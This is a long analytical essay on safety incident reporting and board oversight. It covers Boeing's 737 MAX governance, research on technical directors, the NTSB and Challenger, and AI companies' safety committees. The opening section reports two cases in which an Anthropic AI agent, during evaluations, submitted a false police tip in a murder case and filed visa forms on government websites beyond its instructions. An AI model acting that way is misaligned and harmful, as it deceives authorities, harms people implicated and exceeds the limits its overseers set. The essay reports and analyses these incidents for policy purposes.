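Nobody was hurt, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report either case under the EU, California or New York rules. The visa forms fit the federal definition of a control incident quite well. The police tip is harder to classify. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. The federal definition includes implicit limits, and most people would think one of them was not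 inventing evidence in a murder case, but a company could in good faith read the definition the other way and report nothing.

The dates reveal three separate delays:

| Stage | False police tip | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July 2026 | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 |
| Anthropic finds it | 28 September, 72 days later | Late September |
| Anthropic tells those affected | 7 October, 9 days after finding it | 8 October |
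| Anthropic tells the White House task force | 9 October, 11 days after finding it | 9 October |

Sources disagree on the date of most of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean the State Department heard about them more than 13 months later. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, which would make the delay five to ten weeks. The date of the task force's notice comes from a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

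In Philadelphia, the police heard about the tip after 81 days, and it had gone unnoticed for 72 of them. The reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, so a stricter deadline could not have shortened those 72 days. If Anthropic had been given four business days to tell the police, the police would have heard on 2 October instead of 7 October. The better remedy is to monitor agents while they work, which the federal guidance also recommends.

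Evidence can also be lost when detection is slow. TechRadar says organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so after an 81-day wait a typical victim would have had only nine days left to save them. The same article says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

Anthropic found these cases in a review of old transcripts that it began in July. It then cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", and the White House task force described the activity as unauthorised and fraudulent. The task force also told all AI companies that prompt disclosure was "not optional", but PJ Media notes that it named no penalty for staying silent.

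The criticism was reasonable, but it gives developers a reason not to look for problems. A developer that never reads its transcripts finds no false police tips and gets no bad press about them. The FAA deals with this by treating a pilot's report as evidence of a "constructive attitude". AI companies get no similar credit for looking, and a public list of disclosures may make the most careful developer seem the most dangerous.

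### Should a company get a pilot's immunity?

Hoefer describes the case for protecting candid reports, which may explain what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Such a report helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but it also helps a prosecutor or someone suing the company. He reports that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants reporting rules to cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports.

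The case against protecting reports is that a company might use the protection to avoid paying for harm it caused. A controller or a passenger can notice a pilot's mistake, and the FAA can act on their evidence even if NASA has a report. But when an AI agent misbehaves in a developer's own test, the developer may hold the only record. A rule that kept that record secret or out of court could then protect the company from regulators as well as from the people it harmed.

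Aviation's waiver removes only an FAA penalty. It doesn't stop anyone from suing, and it doesn't apply to accidents. An equivalent waiver for AI would prevent regulators from using near-miss reports to impose fines, but victims could still sue over actual harm. An AI company that asked for immunity from those lawsuits would be asking for more protection than pilots get.

The waiver's other conditions fit a company less well than a pilot. A pilot's error can be plainly accidental. An agent's action may surprise everyone at the company, but managers chose to connect the agent to the internet and decided how closely to watch it. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's staff let testing continue after a security alert. A regulator would have to judge those decisions separately from what the agent did.

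The condition about a clean record is also awkward for AI, because a company running millions of agent tasks probably can't go five years without a violation, as a pilot can reasonably hope to. If one violation removed a developer's protection for five years, the developer would have little reason to report the next near miss. A better rule would withdraw protection when the same kind of failure recurs after the company has had time to fix it.

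The ten-day rule would transfer well to AI, because the ten days can start when the pilot *should* have known. Anthropic told the police within ten days of finding the false tip, but under the FAA's wording a regulator could still ask whether competent monitoring would have caught it in July. A developer could not then extend its deadline by choosing not to look, and one that searched hard would be in a stronger position than one that didn't.

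Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), compare incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They treat who reports, who receives the report, whether it is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous as separate decisions. This helps with the dispute, because a government can put duties on a company while protecting the people who work there. A 2014 European regulation already does this in aviation. Airlines must report specified safety events to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of them, and they generally may not punish employees for what they report. Employees lose that protection for wilful misconduct or for recklessly ignoring an obvious risk.

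AI governance could use the same division. Developers would have to report incidents and tell the people affected, and reporting would not protect them from lawsuits over harm. Engineers could report near misses to a neutral body such as NIST without their employer's permission. Their reports would reveal problems that a company's own reports probably wouldn't, because managers had missed them or preferred not to mention them.

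Hiding an engineer's identity would be harder than hiding a pilot's. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots, so one report without a name is hard to trace. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual test could point to a team of five people. The neutral body would have to withhold some reports and publish only their general lessons. Engineers would also need strong legal protection against dismissal, because their managers might still guess who had written a report.

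## Did Boeing's board miss the 737 MAX danger because it lacked engineers?

Engineers' warnings can also fail to reach their own company's board. Boeing's board learned about MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, only after the first crash, two directors, David Calhoun and Lawrence Kellner, said in interviews for *Safety was ‘a given’* (MacMillan, 2019). Few of the directors had a technical background, so critics asked whether engineers on the board would have caught the danger.

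### Who sat on the board

In May 2019, two months after the second crash, Boeing had 13 directors. Seven were current or former heads of companies in other industries: an airline (Kellner), a drugmaker, an energy utility, a medical device company, a telecoms company and two insurers. Four had held senior posts in government or the military. The other two were Calhoun, a private equity executive who had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman.

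The number of technical members on Boeing's 13-person board depends on the definition. MacMillan found no expert in aircraft safety. If any engineering career counts, Muilenburg clearly qualifies, because he had risen through Boeing as an engineer. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear-trained submarine officer, arguably qualifies too. That makes two, including Muilenburg, the manager whom the other members were supposed to oversee.

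Florian (2019), in *Governance Experts on Boeing*, made a more generous "best guess" at which directors might have relevant safety expertise. Her list included Calhoun, Kellner and the directors from the drug and medical device companies. They had run businesses where safety mattered, but they may not have been able to judge a flight-control system.

### What the directors asked about the MAX

Much of the evidence about the board's work comes from shareholders who sued the directors. They obtained more than 44,100 internal documents, including board minutes from 2010 onwards, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2020). *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) sets out the shareholders' allegations in detail. The judge had to accept them as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead, and the case never went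 to trial.

The shareholders alleged that speed and cost dominated the decision to build the MAX. Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient A320, and an entirely new Boeing could take ten years, compared with six for a 737 with new engines. The directors approved the new engines in August 2011, after asking about engine options, staff, possible delays and the penalties in customer contracts. According to the shareholders, nobody asked how larger engines might affect safety. MacMillan, who spoke to three people present at the board's meetings, makes the weaker claim that the directors asked no detailed questions about safety. One former director told him that safety "was just a given."

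An engineer on the board might have asked how larger engines would affect the aircraft's handling. But nobody at that meeting could have asked about MCAS's single sensor, because Boeing turned to software only later, after changes to the aircraft's shape had failed to fix the handling problem. The board also let James McNerney, then chief executive, settle the final design without further approval. When engineers made MCAS more powerful in 2016, the directors had no scheduled opportunity to question the change.

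None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but the shareholders alleged that it concentrated on money, suppliers and production, and never discussed the MAX's safety before the grounding. Employees could take concerns to Boeing's Safety Review Board, a group of middle managers with no link to the directors.

Calhoun told MacMillan that it made no sense to fill a board with aviation or safety experts, and that the directors received regular updates on the FAA's certification of the aircraft. But important FAA engineers didn't know how powerful MCAS had become, so those updates could have given the directors false comfort. Charles Elson, a specialist in corporate governance, said that directors don't need to interfere in an aircraft's design but should make sure that the design process is safe.

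### Between the two crashes

The case for an engineer on the board is stronger for the months between the crashes, because the flaw was public by then. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned in its emergency directive that a false reading from a single sensor could repeatedly push the nose down. A director who understood flight controls would probably have asked why Boeing had designed the plane so that one sensor could do this.

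Muilenburg had first written to the directors about the crash two days before the directive. He told them the MAX was safe, without mentioning MCAS. The directors first met to discuss the crash on 23 November, in an optional phone call. In notes prepared for the call, managers explained MCAS and a planned software change but also defended Boeing's existing instructions to pilots. The call has no minutes, so it isn't clear what the directors asked.

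At its regular meeting in December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash, among other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs, unless it saw a need to start sooner. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed 13 days later.

Calhoun had looked into MCAS after the first crash and decided that the engineering behind it was "sound and well-executed". His experience in the aircraft engine business evidently did not help him see the flaw.

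### What the law expects of directors

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to oversee their company. They must make a genuine effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, then use it and not knowingly ignore its warnings. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case.

The duty is easy to meet. Directors breach it only if they act in bad faith, meaning that they know they are failing to do their job. Shareholders have to prove this, and showing gross negligence isn't enough.

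Shareholders sue on behalf of the company, which receives any compensation. But a board normally decides whether its company goes to court. Before a case can proceed, shareholders must also show that at least half of the directors could not make that decision fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves.

In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind against the directors of an ice cream company whose products had spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and killed three customers. The directors had left food safety to the managers. The court held that a board must be especially rigorous in overseeing risks that are "mission critical" to its business. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place the Boeing case in a series of recent rulings that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product safety failures.

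### The ruling and the settlement

On 7 September 2021 Zurn let the main claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. Aircraft safety was as critical to Boeing as food safety was to the ice cream company, and the shareholders had described similar gaps in oversight:

- No committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety.
- The board did not discuss aircraft safety regularly or schedule time for it.
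- Managers had no duty to report to the board on safety, so they chose what to tell it, which was mostly good news.
- Managers knew about serious warnings that never reached the board.

She also accepted the shareholders' claim that the directors had ignored the Lion Air crash as a warning. She rejected the argument that the board had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the MAX, because a company can meet the regulator's rules while its board has no system of its own for overseeing safety.

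Zurn thought the directors' own words showed that they knew of these shortcomings. On 15 March 2019 Arthur Collins, a director who had run the medical device company Medtronic, suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that Medtronic's board had begun every meeting with product quality and safety, before financial results. Another former Boeing director, John Biggs, said the board had no "tools" to oversee safety.

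This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Collins and Biggs may have recognised the problem only in hindsight. Collins wrote his email five days after the second crash, and added that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. Biggs had left the board in 2011 but made his remark to MacMillan in 2019. The directors replied in the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the ruling relied on a partial record and that the full record would support them.

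The two sides settled in November 2021, before a trial could test either account. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. According to ISS Governance's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*, the directors were fully insured, so the settlement gave future directors little financial reason to be more careful.

Boeing also agreed to add, within a year, a director with expertise in aviation, aerospace, engineering or product safety oversight, and to keep at least three such directors on the board, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. A former airline executive might qualify without being an engineer. Boeing had to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and hire an ombudsman to help employees who raised safety concerns and feared retaliation.

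### The Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing had begun to change its board before the lawsuit ended. In April 2019 it set up a temporary committee of four directors, led by Giambastiani, to review how the company designed and built aircraft. The shareholders alleged that he was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August on the temporary committee's advice.

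Boeing (2019) named Giambastiani as chair of the safety committee, with Kellner and Lynn Good, the head of Duke Energy, as members. It cited their experience in regulated industries and government bodies where safety is paramount. None of the three had spent their career designing aircraft. Kellner had led the audit committee at the time of the crashes. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended voting him off the board, arguing that the audit committee should have done more to identify the MAX's risks.

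The board's other recommendations did more to get bad news to executives and directors. Engineers throughout Boeing would report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive and review every safety report. A new safety organisation would investigate employees' complaints and answer to the Aerospace Safety Committee as well as to senior managers. The employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf would report to this organisation.

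The board also began to consider safety experience when choosing directors. Later appointees included John Richardson, an admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and David Joyce, an engineer who had led General Electric's aircraft engine business. By January 2024 more than half of the directors had joined since 2019, according to *Boeing's board faces scrutiny yet again* (MacLellan, 2024). Later that year Kelly Ortberg, a mechanical engineer, became chief executive, and Steven Mollenkopf, an electrical engineer who had joined the board in 2020, became chairman.

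### The door plug blowout

Shareholders sued again after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug in January 2024, but *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) described a very different board. The members of its Aerospace Safety Committee were independent of management and had extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

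The accident began with faulty rivets in the fuselage that Spirit AeroSystems built and delivered to Boeing. To reach them, Boeing workers removed four bolts and opened the door plug. They closed it again without putting the bolts back, recording the work or getting an inspector to check it. Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs.

Managers had told the directors about Spirit's defects, the repairs they required and the inexperience of the workforce, though no director could have known about four bolts on one aircraft. In 2023 the directors also received a report that workers were wrongly signing off manufacturing steps at about the same rate as in 2021. An engineer might have seen that inexperienced people doing extra repairs with unreliable records could easily leave something out. The committee had members capable of noticing this, but the accident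 still happened.

| | After the Lion Air crash, 2018 | After the door plug blowout, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| How directors heard about safety problems | When Muilenburg chose to tell them | Regular reports, with serious events reported within 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
| First meeting about the accident | Optional phone call after 25 days | Committee meeting within a day |
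| What directors did next | Put off their own investigation | Met twice more within a week, then arranged a factory inspection |

The faster response is an improvement, but it came after the accident and resulted more from the committee and its reporting rules than from anyone's knowledge of engineering. Experts disagreed about whether the board itself had improved. MacLellan quotes Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist and Boeing shareholder, who called it "a bad board". Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, told MacLellan that she would have chosen this board for Boeing, but warned that a company's culture takes time to change.

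On 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the second lawsuit. She found that the directors had received general warnings about risks that managers were already working on, many of them unrelated to the blowout. The board had also taken some action, such as authorising Boeing to invest $100 million in Spirit in October 2023. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) notes that bad faith remains hard to show even after high-profile accidents. The directors won because they had made an honest effort, and the court didn't have to decide whether they had done the job well.

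### Missing expertise, missing information or wrong incentives?

The board's lack of information best explains why it did nothing before the first crash. Boeing already employed people who understood the danger. In late 2015 one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, a question an engineer on the board might have asked, but the concern never reached the directors. Calhoun and Kellner had an obvious reason to say that nobody had told them about MCAS. But the shareholders, who had a strong incentive to prove otherwise, drew on over 630,000 pages of documents, and in their account the directors also knew nothing about its flaws.

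Directors don't need an engineering degree to demand better information, though. Collins had been on Boeing's board since 2007 and knew from Medtronic how to put safety first at every meeting. Calhoun had served on Medtronic's board too. Someone on Boeing's board could have proposed the same practice years before the crashes.

The wrong incentives may explain why no director spoke up. The board wanted Boeing to deliver 57 of its 737s a month, and directors heard far more about production than about safety. Between the crashes, they approved a $20 billion plan to buy back shares. They also raised Muilenburg's pay by 27 percent, to $23.4 million, citing a "very strong year," although the Lion Air crash had happened that year. Although these decisions show what the board rewarded, we can't tell from them why any one director kept quiet.

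The evidence about managers is more direct. According to the shareholders, engineers proposed a way to detect false readings from the sensor in 2013, and managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. After the FAA's directive in November 2018, Muilenburg warned a colleague that changes to the flight manual must not hold up deliveries. Managers under this kind of pressure also have a reason to keep bad news from the board, so the wrong incentives can leave directors without information they need.

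Muilenburg was an engineer and still told the directors that the MAX was safe, which makes it harder to blame missing expertise. But he had a strong interest in keeping the aircraft flying, and an independent engineer might have judged the same facts differently. Elson told Florian that a project like the MAX raises many engineering questions, so a board needs people with the specialised knowledge to monitor it. The door plug blowout is also limited evidence against having experts on the board, because it was one production mistake and nobody can count the accidents that the newer directors may have helped prevent.

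An independent engineer on Boeing's board would have had the best chance to make a difference in the four months between the FAA's directive and the second crash. By then the single-sensor problem was public and Boeing was working on a fix. But the engineer would have had to persuade the other directors to overrule Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman. The FAA, which had many engineers, let the aircraft keep flying even though it expected more crashes without a fix.

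## What do studies show about boards with technical members?

Boeing's history alone can't show whether having more engineers on the board would have made the company safer. Researchers can compare many companies to see whether those with more technical directors have fewer accidents, injuries or defective products, but very few have tried. No published study seems to compare companies' safety records by the number of engineers on their boards.

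Companies are appointing expert directors, and *Specialist Directors* (2024) describes growing pressure from investors, regulators and courts to recruit people with particular skills, such as knowledge of cybersecurity or climate. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also asks companies whose sites could cause a major accident to have at least one board member or senior leader who is "fully conversant in major hazards" (*Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool*, 2022). This request is sensible, but it is based more on judgment than on data.

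### How little direct evidence there is

Reviews of the research have mostly found gaps. In *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (2021), Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues report a "total lack of research" on how boards affect safety at work. HSE's *Exploring the relationships between corporate governance and safety* (2023), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, concluded that it was not yet clear whether good corporate governance leads to good safety.

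HSE then examined ten major accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes and a fatal refinery explosion in Pembroke in 2011. It found that boards had misunderstood risks, dismissed bad news and demanded positive reports. But it looked only at organisations that had major accidents, and it suspects that these faults are common elsewhere. If boards at accident-free companies misunderstand risks just as often, the misunderstanding doesn't explain the accidents.

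There is more research on senior managers. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reviewed 80 studies and found that managers who visit sites, set clear safety goals and check progress can improve safety. Only one of the 80 was a randomised trial, and the review did not grade the quality of individual studies. It also covers the managers whom directors oversee, so it provides little evidence about who should sit on the board.

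The closest thing to a direct test is *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), which covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 but has details of the directors for only 107 of the airlines. The study compares the average number of academic and professional qualifications per director on each board with the airline's accidents the following year, excluding those caused by crime or wildlife.

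One extra qualification per director was associated with about 86 percent fewer accidents. The effect was only slightly smaller when the researchers also controlled for the airline's finances, maintenance spending and chief executive. This estimate is far too large to take literally, because it implies that an eleven-member board could cut accidents by 30 percent by replacing a director who has two qualifications with one who has four.

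Before statistical adjustment, there was almost no difference: directors averaged 1.94 qualifications in years when their airline had an accident and 1.95 in years when it didn't. The effect appears only after adjustment, and the account of how that was done seems inconsistent. The paper describes comparing each airline with itself over time, which should remove any permanent differences between airlines. Yet it also reports an effect for whether the airline's home country has a legal system of English origin, which never changes for a given airline and so could not be measured this way. The better-qualified boards may have belonged to airlines that were safer for other reasons.

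The measure is also a poor guide to technical knowledge, because it counts a law degree the same as a degree in aeronautical engineering. At most, the study gives weak evidence that better-qualified boards oversee safer airlines. It also found more accidents at airlines whose directors held more seats on other boards, which makes sense if overseeing safety takes time as well as knowledge.

Accidents are rare, which makes it hard for any study of this kind to detect an effect. In the data on directors' qualifications, airlines had accidents in 96 of 986 airline-years, or about one in ten. If a technical director reduced accidents by a fifth, then by a standard calculation, a simple comparison would need about 3,500 airline-years with such a director and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The main analysis of boards had 576 airline-years in total. A study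 that small can easily miss a real benefit and is likely to exaggerate the size of any it finds.

### Doctors on hospital boards

Hospitals are in some ways a better comparison because they treat many patients and measure the results. In *Clinicians on the board* (2013), Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas studied English public hospitals from 2006 to 2009. Hospitals with a larger share of clinicians on their boards received better quality ratings, mainly because of the doctors. The researchers did not find the same support for nurses and other health professionals. They also tested whether doctors were joining the boards of already successful hospitals, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

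This is some of the best evidence in favour of technical members. But English hospital boards include senior managers as well as outsiders, and each board must have a medical director. Many of the doctors in the study therefore worked at the hospital they helped govern and could see its problems for themselves. An engineer who visits a manufacturer several times a year for board meetings doesn't have that advantage.

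In 2010 Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein published a survey of more than 700 people who chaired the boards of non-profit American hospitals. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of the board's top two priorities. Among hospitals with poor results, no chair thought their hospital was worse than the typical one. These boards had access to published measures of quality, so the chairs didn't need a medical degree to find out how their hospitals compared.

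### Financial experts on bank boards

At a bank, the nearest equivalent of an engineer is a director who understands finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse during it. In a 2010 draft, the damage during the crisis was greater at larger banks.

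Minton and colleagues found that their results were not explained by powerful chief executives picking compliant experts to approve their plans. They think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. An expert can recognise a profitable risk that a cautious non-expert would reject, and may be right about it until conditions change.

Experts can also be strict overseers. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) found that companies manipulated their reported earnings less when directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. Companies with more of these directors on the pay committee also gave their chief executives less excess pay. These committees have a clear duty to watch for such problems, so the findings are consistent with expertise making a board better at whatever it is already trying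 to do. An engineer may therefore help a board find dangers if it wants to find them, but may mostly help a board preoccupied with deliveries to deliver faster.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. When a bank fails, much of the loss can fall on depositors or taxpayers, which gives its shareholders an unusual reason to welcome risk, whereas a manufacturer whose aircraft crash loses orders and pays compensation. Still, the banking evidence is a good reason not to assume that more knowledgeable boards are more cautious.

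### Women directors and medical recalls

The most informative research on boards and defective products is about directors' gender, not their expertise. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tests whether companies made different recall decisions after women joined their boards, using 4,271 recalls by 92 medical product companies from 2002 to 2013.

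The researchers counted recalls, which the US regulator sorts into three classes by how dangerous the defect is, and the days between a company first learning of a defect and starting the recall. They compared each company with itself as its board changed, so permanent differences between companies could not produce the result. They also allowed for changes in sales, the number of products, research spending and past recalls.

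Women made up 14 percent of the average board. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a typical difference between boards) was associated with 30 percent more recalls for the least serious defects, or about three more per company over the whole period. Recalls for the most dangerous defects began 16 days sooner, though their timing seemed to change only when a board had at least two women.

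Recall speed is an especially useful measure because managers generally share a recall committee's findings with the board, which gives directors a chance to affect how long the company waits. A researcher could use the same method to study engineers by recording when each one joined a board and whether recalls then came sooner. The researcher would also have to read directors' biographies and decide who counts as technical.

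The results don't show that engineers would have the same effect, and other kinds of experience seem to matter too. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found fewer workplace injuries at companies whose chief executives had broad rather than specialised experience, and at companies with a lawyer in senior management. If generalists, lawyers and women are all associated with better safety, technical knowledge is only one of several characteristics worth testing.

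### When companies had to change their boards

The best way to find out whether a board affects safety is to study a change that companies did not choose. American stock exchanges imposed one in 2003 by requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Some companies already met this requirement, and the others had to change their boards.

Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* describes a study of 377 companies from 1996 to 2008, 88 of which had to make their boards independent. The researchers measured the change in injury rates at those 88 companies' workplaces and subtracted the change at the others over the same years. This removes any trend that affected all the companies, such as safer machinery. By this measure, injuries and illnesses at the 88 companies fell by 9 to 10 percent of the average rate.

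The affected companies also spent more on safety and more often tied their chief executive's pay to it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). The effect was smaller where unions were strong, perhaps because unions were already pushing companies to spend enough.

This is better evidence than the airline study, though it has two weaknesses. Before the rule, the affected companies had about 4.4 more injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers than the others, so they had more room to improve and might have improved anyway. The change in pay could also have led managers to under-report injuries, which Lloyd's Register Foundation warns sometimes happens when pay is linked to safety figures. The extra spending on safety makes it unlikely that under-reporting explains the whole fall.

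The rule required independence but not expertise. Its effects suggest that outsiders without special technical knowledge can improve safety by spending more on it and giving managers a reason to care about it.

### Why an expert board can look worse

Most companies choose their own directors, so simple comparisons between companies with and without engineers on their boards are unreliable. A company that already takes safety seriously may be more likely to appoint an engineer, which would make engineers seem more useful than they are. A company with an unusually dangerous product may also want one, which would make engineers seem useless or even harmful.

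Companies also change their boards after trouble. Fardnia (2020), in *Essays in Corporate Governance*, found that companies tend to add independent directors after their shareholders sue them. Boeing recruited directors with engineering and safety experience after the 737 MAX crashes. A study comparing boards in 2022 with accidents over the previous five years would therefore associate these directors with two crashes that happened before they joined. Using the board from the year before each accident reduces this problem, but a company may appoint an engineer to its board because it expects trouble.

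Records of defects create another difficulty, because a company can only recall a product after someone finds the fault. Here is an invented example of two companies that make similar products:

| | Company A, with an engineer on its board | Company B, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous defects in its products | 10 | 20 |
| Share that it finds | 80 percent | 25 percent |
| Recalls | 8 | 5 |
| Defects left in use | 2 | 15 |

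Company A began with half as many defects and left far fewer in customers' hands, but it had 60 percent more recalls, so a researcher who counts recalls would think it less safe. The researcher cannot see the first and last rows of the table, because nobody has a list of the defects that a company failed to find.

The same question applies to the medical recalls. IMD, a Swiss business school, notes that companies can hide minor defects from regulators. Companies with more women on their boards may therefore have had more minor recalls because they hid fewer defects, not because they made worse products. They also recalled dangerous products faster, which fits this explanation. But the number of days to a recall can mislead, because the count starts when a company finds a defect, and a company that avoids looking finds it later.

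Deaths and serious injuries are a better measure because they are much harder to hide. But they are also rarer, so researchers need to study more companies or more years. A sensible study would combine several measures, and researchers could be most confident in its results when deaths fall, recalls come sooner and reports of minor problems go up.

Counting experts is also hard. Researchers usually judge directors' expertise from their published career histories, which show what someone knows but not whether they spoke up. A researcher who interviewed Canadian directors reports in Canadian Accountant that having expertise in an area does not guarantee that a director will use it on the board.

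A regulator that decided to require a technical director at every company with hazardous sites could settle much of this by introducing the rule in stages and choosing by lottery which companies went first. Comparing the early group with the others would remove the problem of companies choosing for themselves whether to appoint one. The comparison would still need hundreds of companies and several years, so it would suit workplace injuries better than airline crashes, which are much rarer.

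### Who has to be an expert at the NTSB?

The NTSB cannot be studied statistically because it is a single board with five seats. The law requires at least three of its members to be appointed for their technical qualifications, professional standing and proven knowledge of accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors (the study of how people work with machines), transportation safety or transportation regulation.

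Someone who has spent a career on transport rules can qualify under that list without any training in engineering, and the other two members need no technical background. The President could therefore legally nominate, and the Senate confirm, a board of regulators and lawyers with no engineers.

This matters less than it would at a company, because most of the NTSB's expertise is among the career staff who draft its reports. Jennifer Homendy, who led the board during its inquiry into the Washington collision, had worked for years on transport safety as a congressional aide. The report was still highly technical and very critical of the FAA.

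Members make a difference when the evidence leaves room for judgment. After the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in 2009, investigators knew that the pilots had probably been tired but could not say how much fatigue had contributed. Deborah Hersman, then the chairman and a former congressional aide, wanted to list it as a contributing factor. The other two members, Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, and Christopher Hart, a lawyer and pilot with engineering degrees, disagreed, and the board left it out. Sumwalt and Hart had more technical experience, but that doesn't prove they were right. The three disagreed partly about how much evidence the board should need before it names a cause.

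### Feynman and the Challenger commission

The best-known technical member of any investigating board is probably the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed 13 people to find out why. William Rogers, a lawyer and former secretary of state, led the commission, but most members had a technical background. They included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride, the test pilot Chuck Yeager and several aerospace engineers.

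Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but the morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. At a televised hearing on 11 February, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it in iced water. When he took it out and loosened the clamp, the rubber stayed squashed for several seconds. Viewers could understand the problem without following NASA's technical testimony.

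Feynman designed the demonstration, but two other commissioners helped lead him to the problem. Ride had quietly given Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general, a NASA document showing that O-rings stiffened in the cold. To protect her as the source, Kutyna told Feynman that he had been working on a car's carburettor and wondered what cold did to its rubber seals. He told the full story only after Ride's death in 2012.

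Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had understood the danger before anyone on the commission. The night before the launch, they recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission heard about this because Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol engineer, volunteered it at a closed hearing.

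The commission's technical skill mattered more in analysing the flight records. Before the launch, the engineers had looked only at earlier flights with damaged O-rings and seen damage at both high and low temperatures. The commission added the flights without damage, which revealed the link with cold. O-rings were damaged on all four flights below 66°F but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. Studying only companies that have had accidents can hide patterns in the same way.

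Feynman also talked to NASA's engineers himself. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost two, or about one in every 68 flights.

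Several other commissioners had the training to question the managers' figure. Feynman went to the engineers to check it, then threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it included his account of these estimates and what the engineers had told him. His account appeared as an appendix.

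## Who sits on the safety boards of AI companies, and what can they stop?

Boeing made a board committee responsible for aircraft safety only after two crashes. OpenAI gave a committee similar responsibility for AI safety in 2024, before AI had caused a comparable disaster, and Anthropic now has such a committee too. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how many AI specialists oversee safety and in what those people can stop.

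### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that trains and sells OpenAI's models. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, to which OpenAI named four members in 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee still had four members in November 2025.

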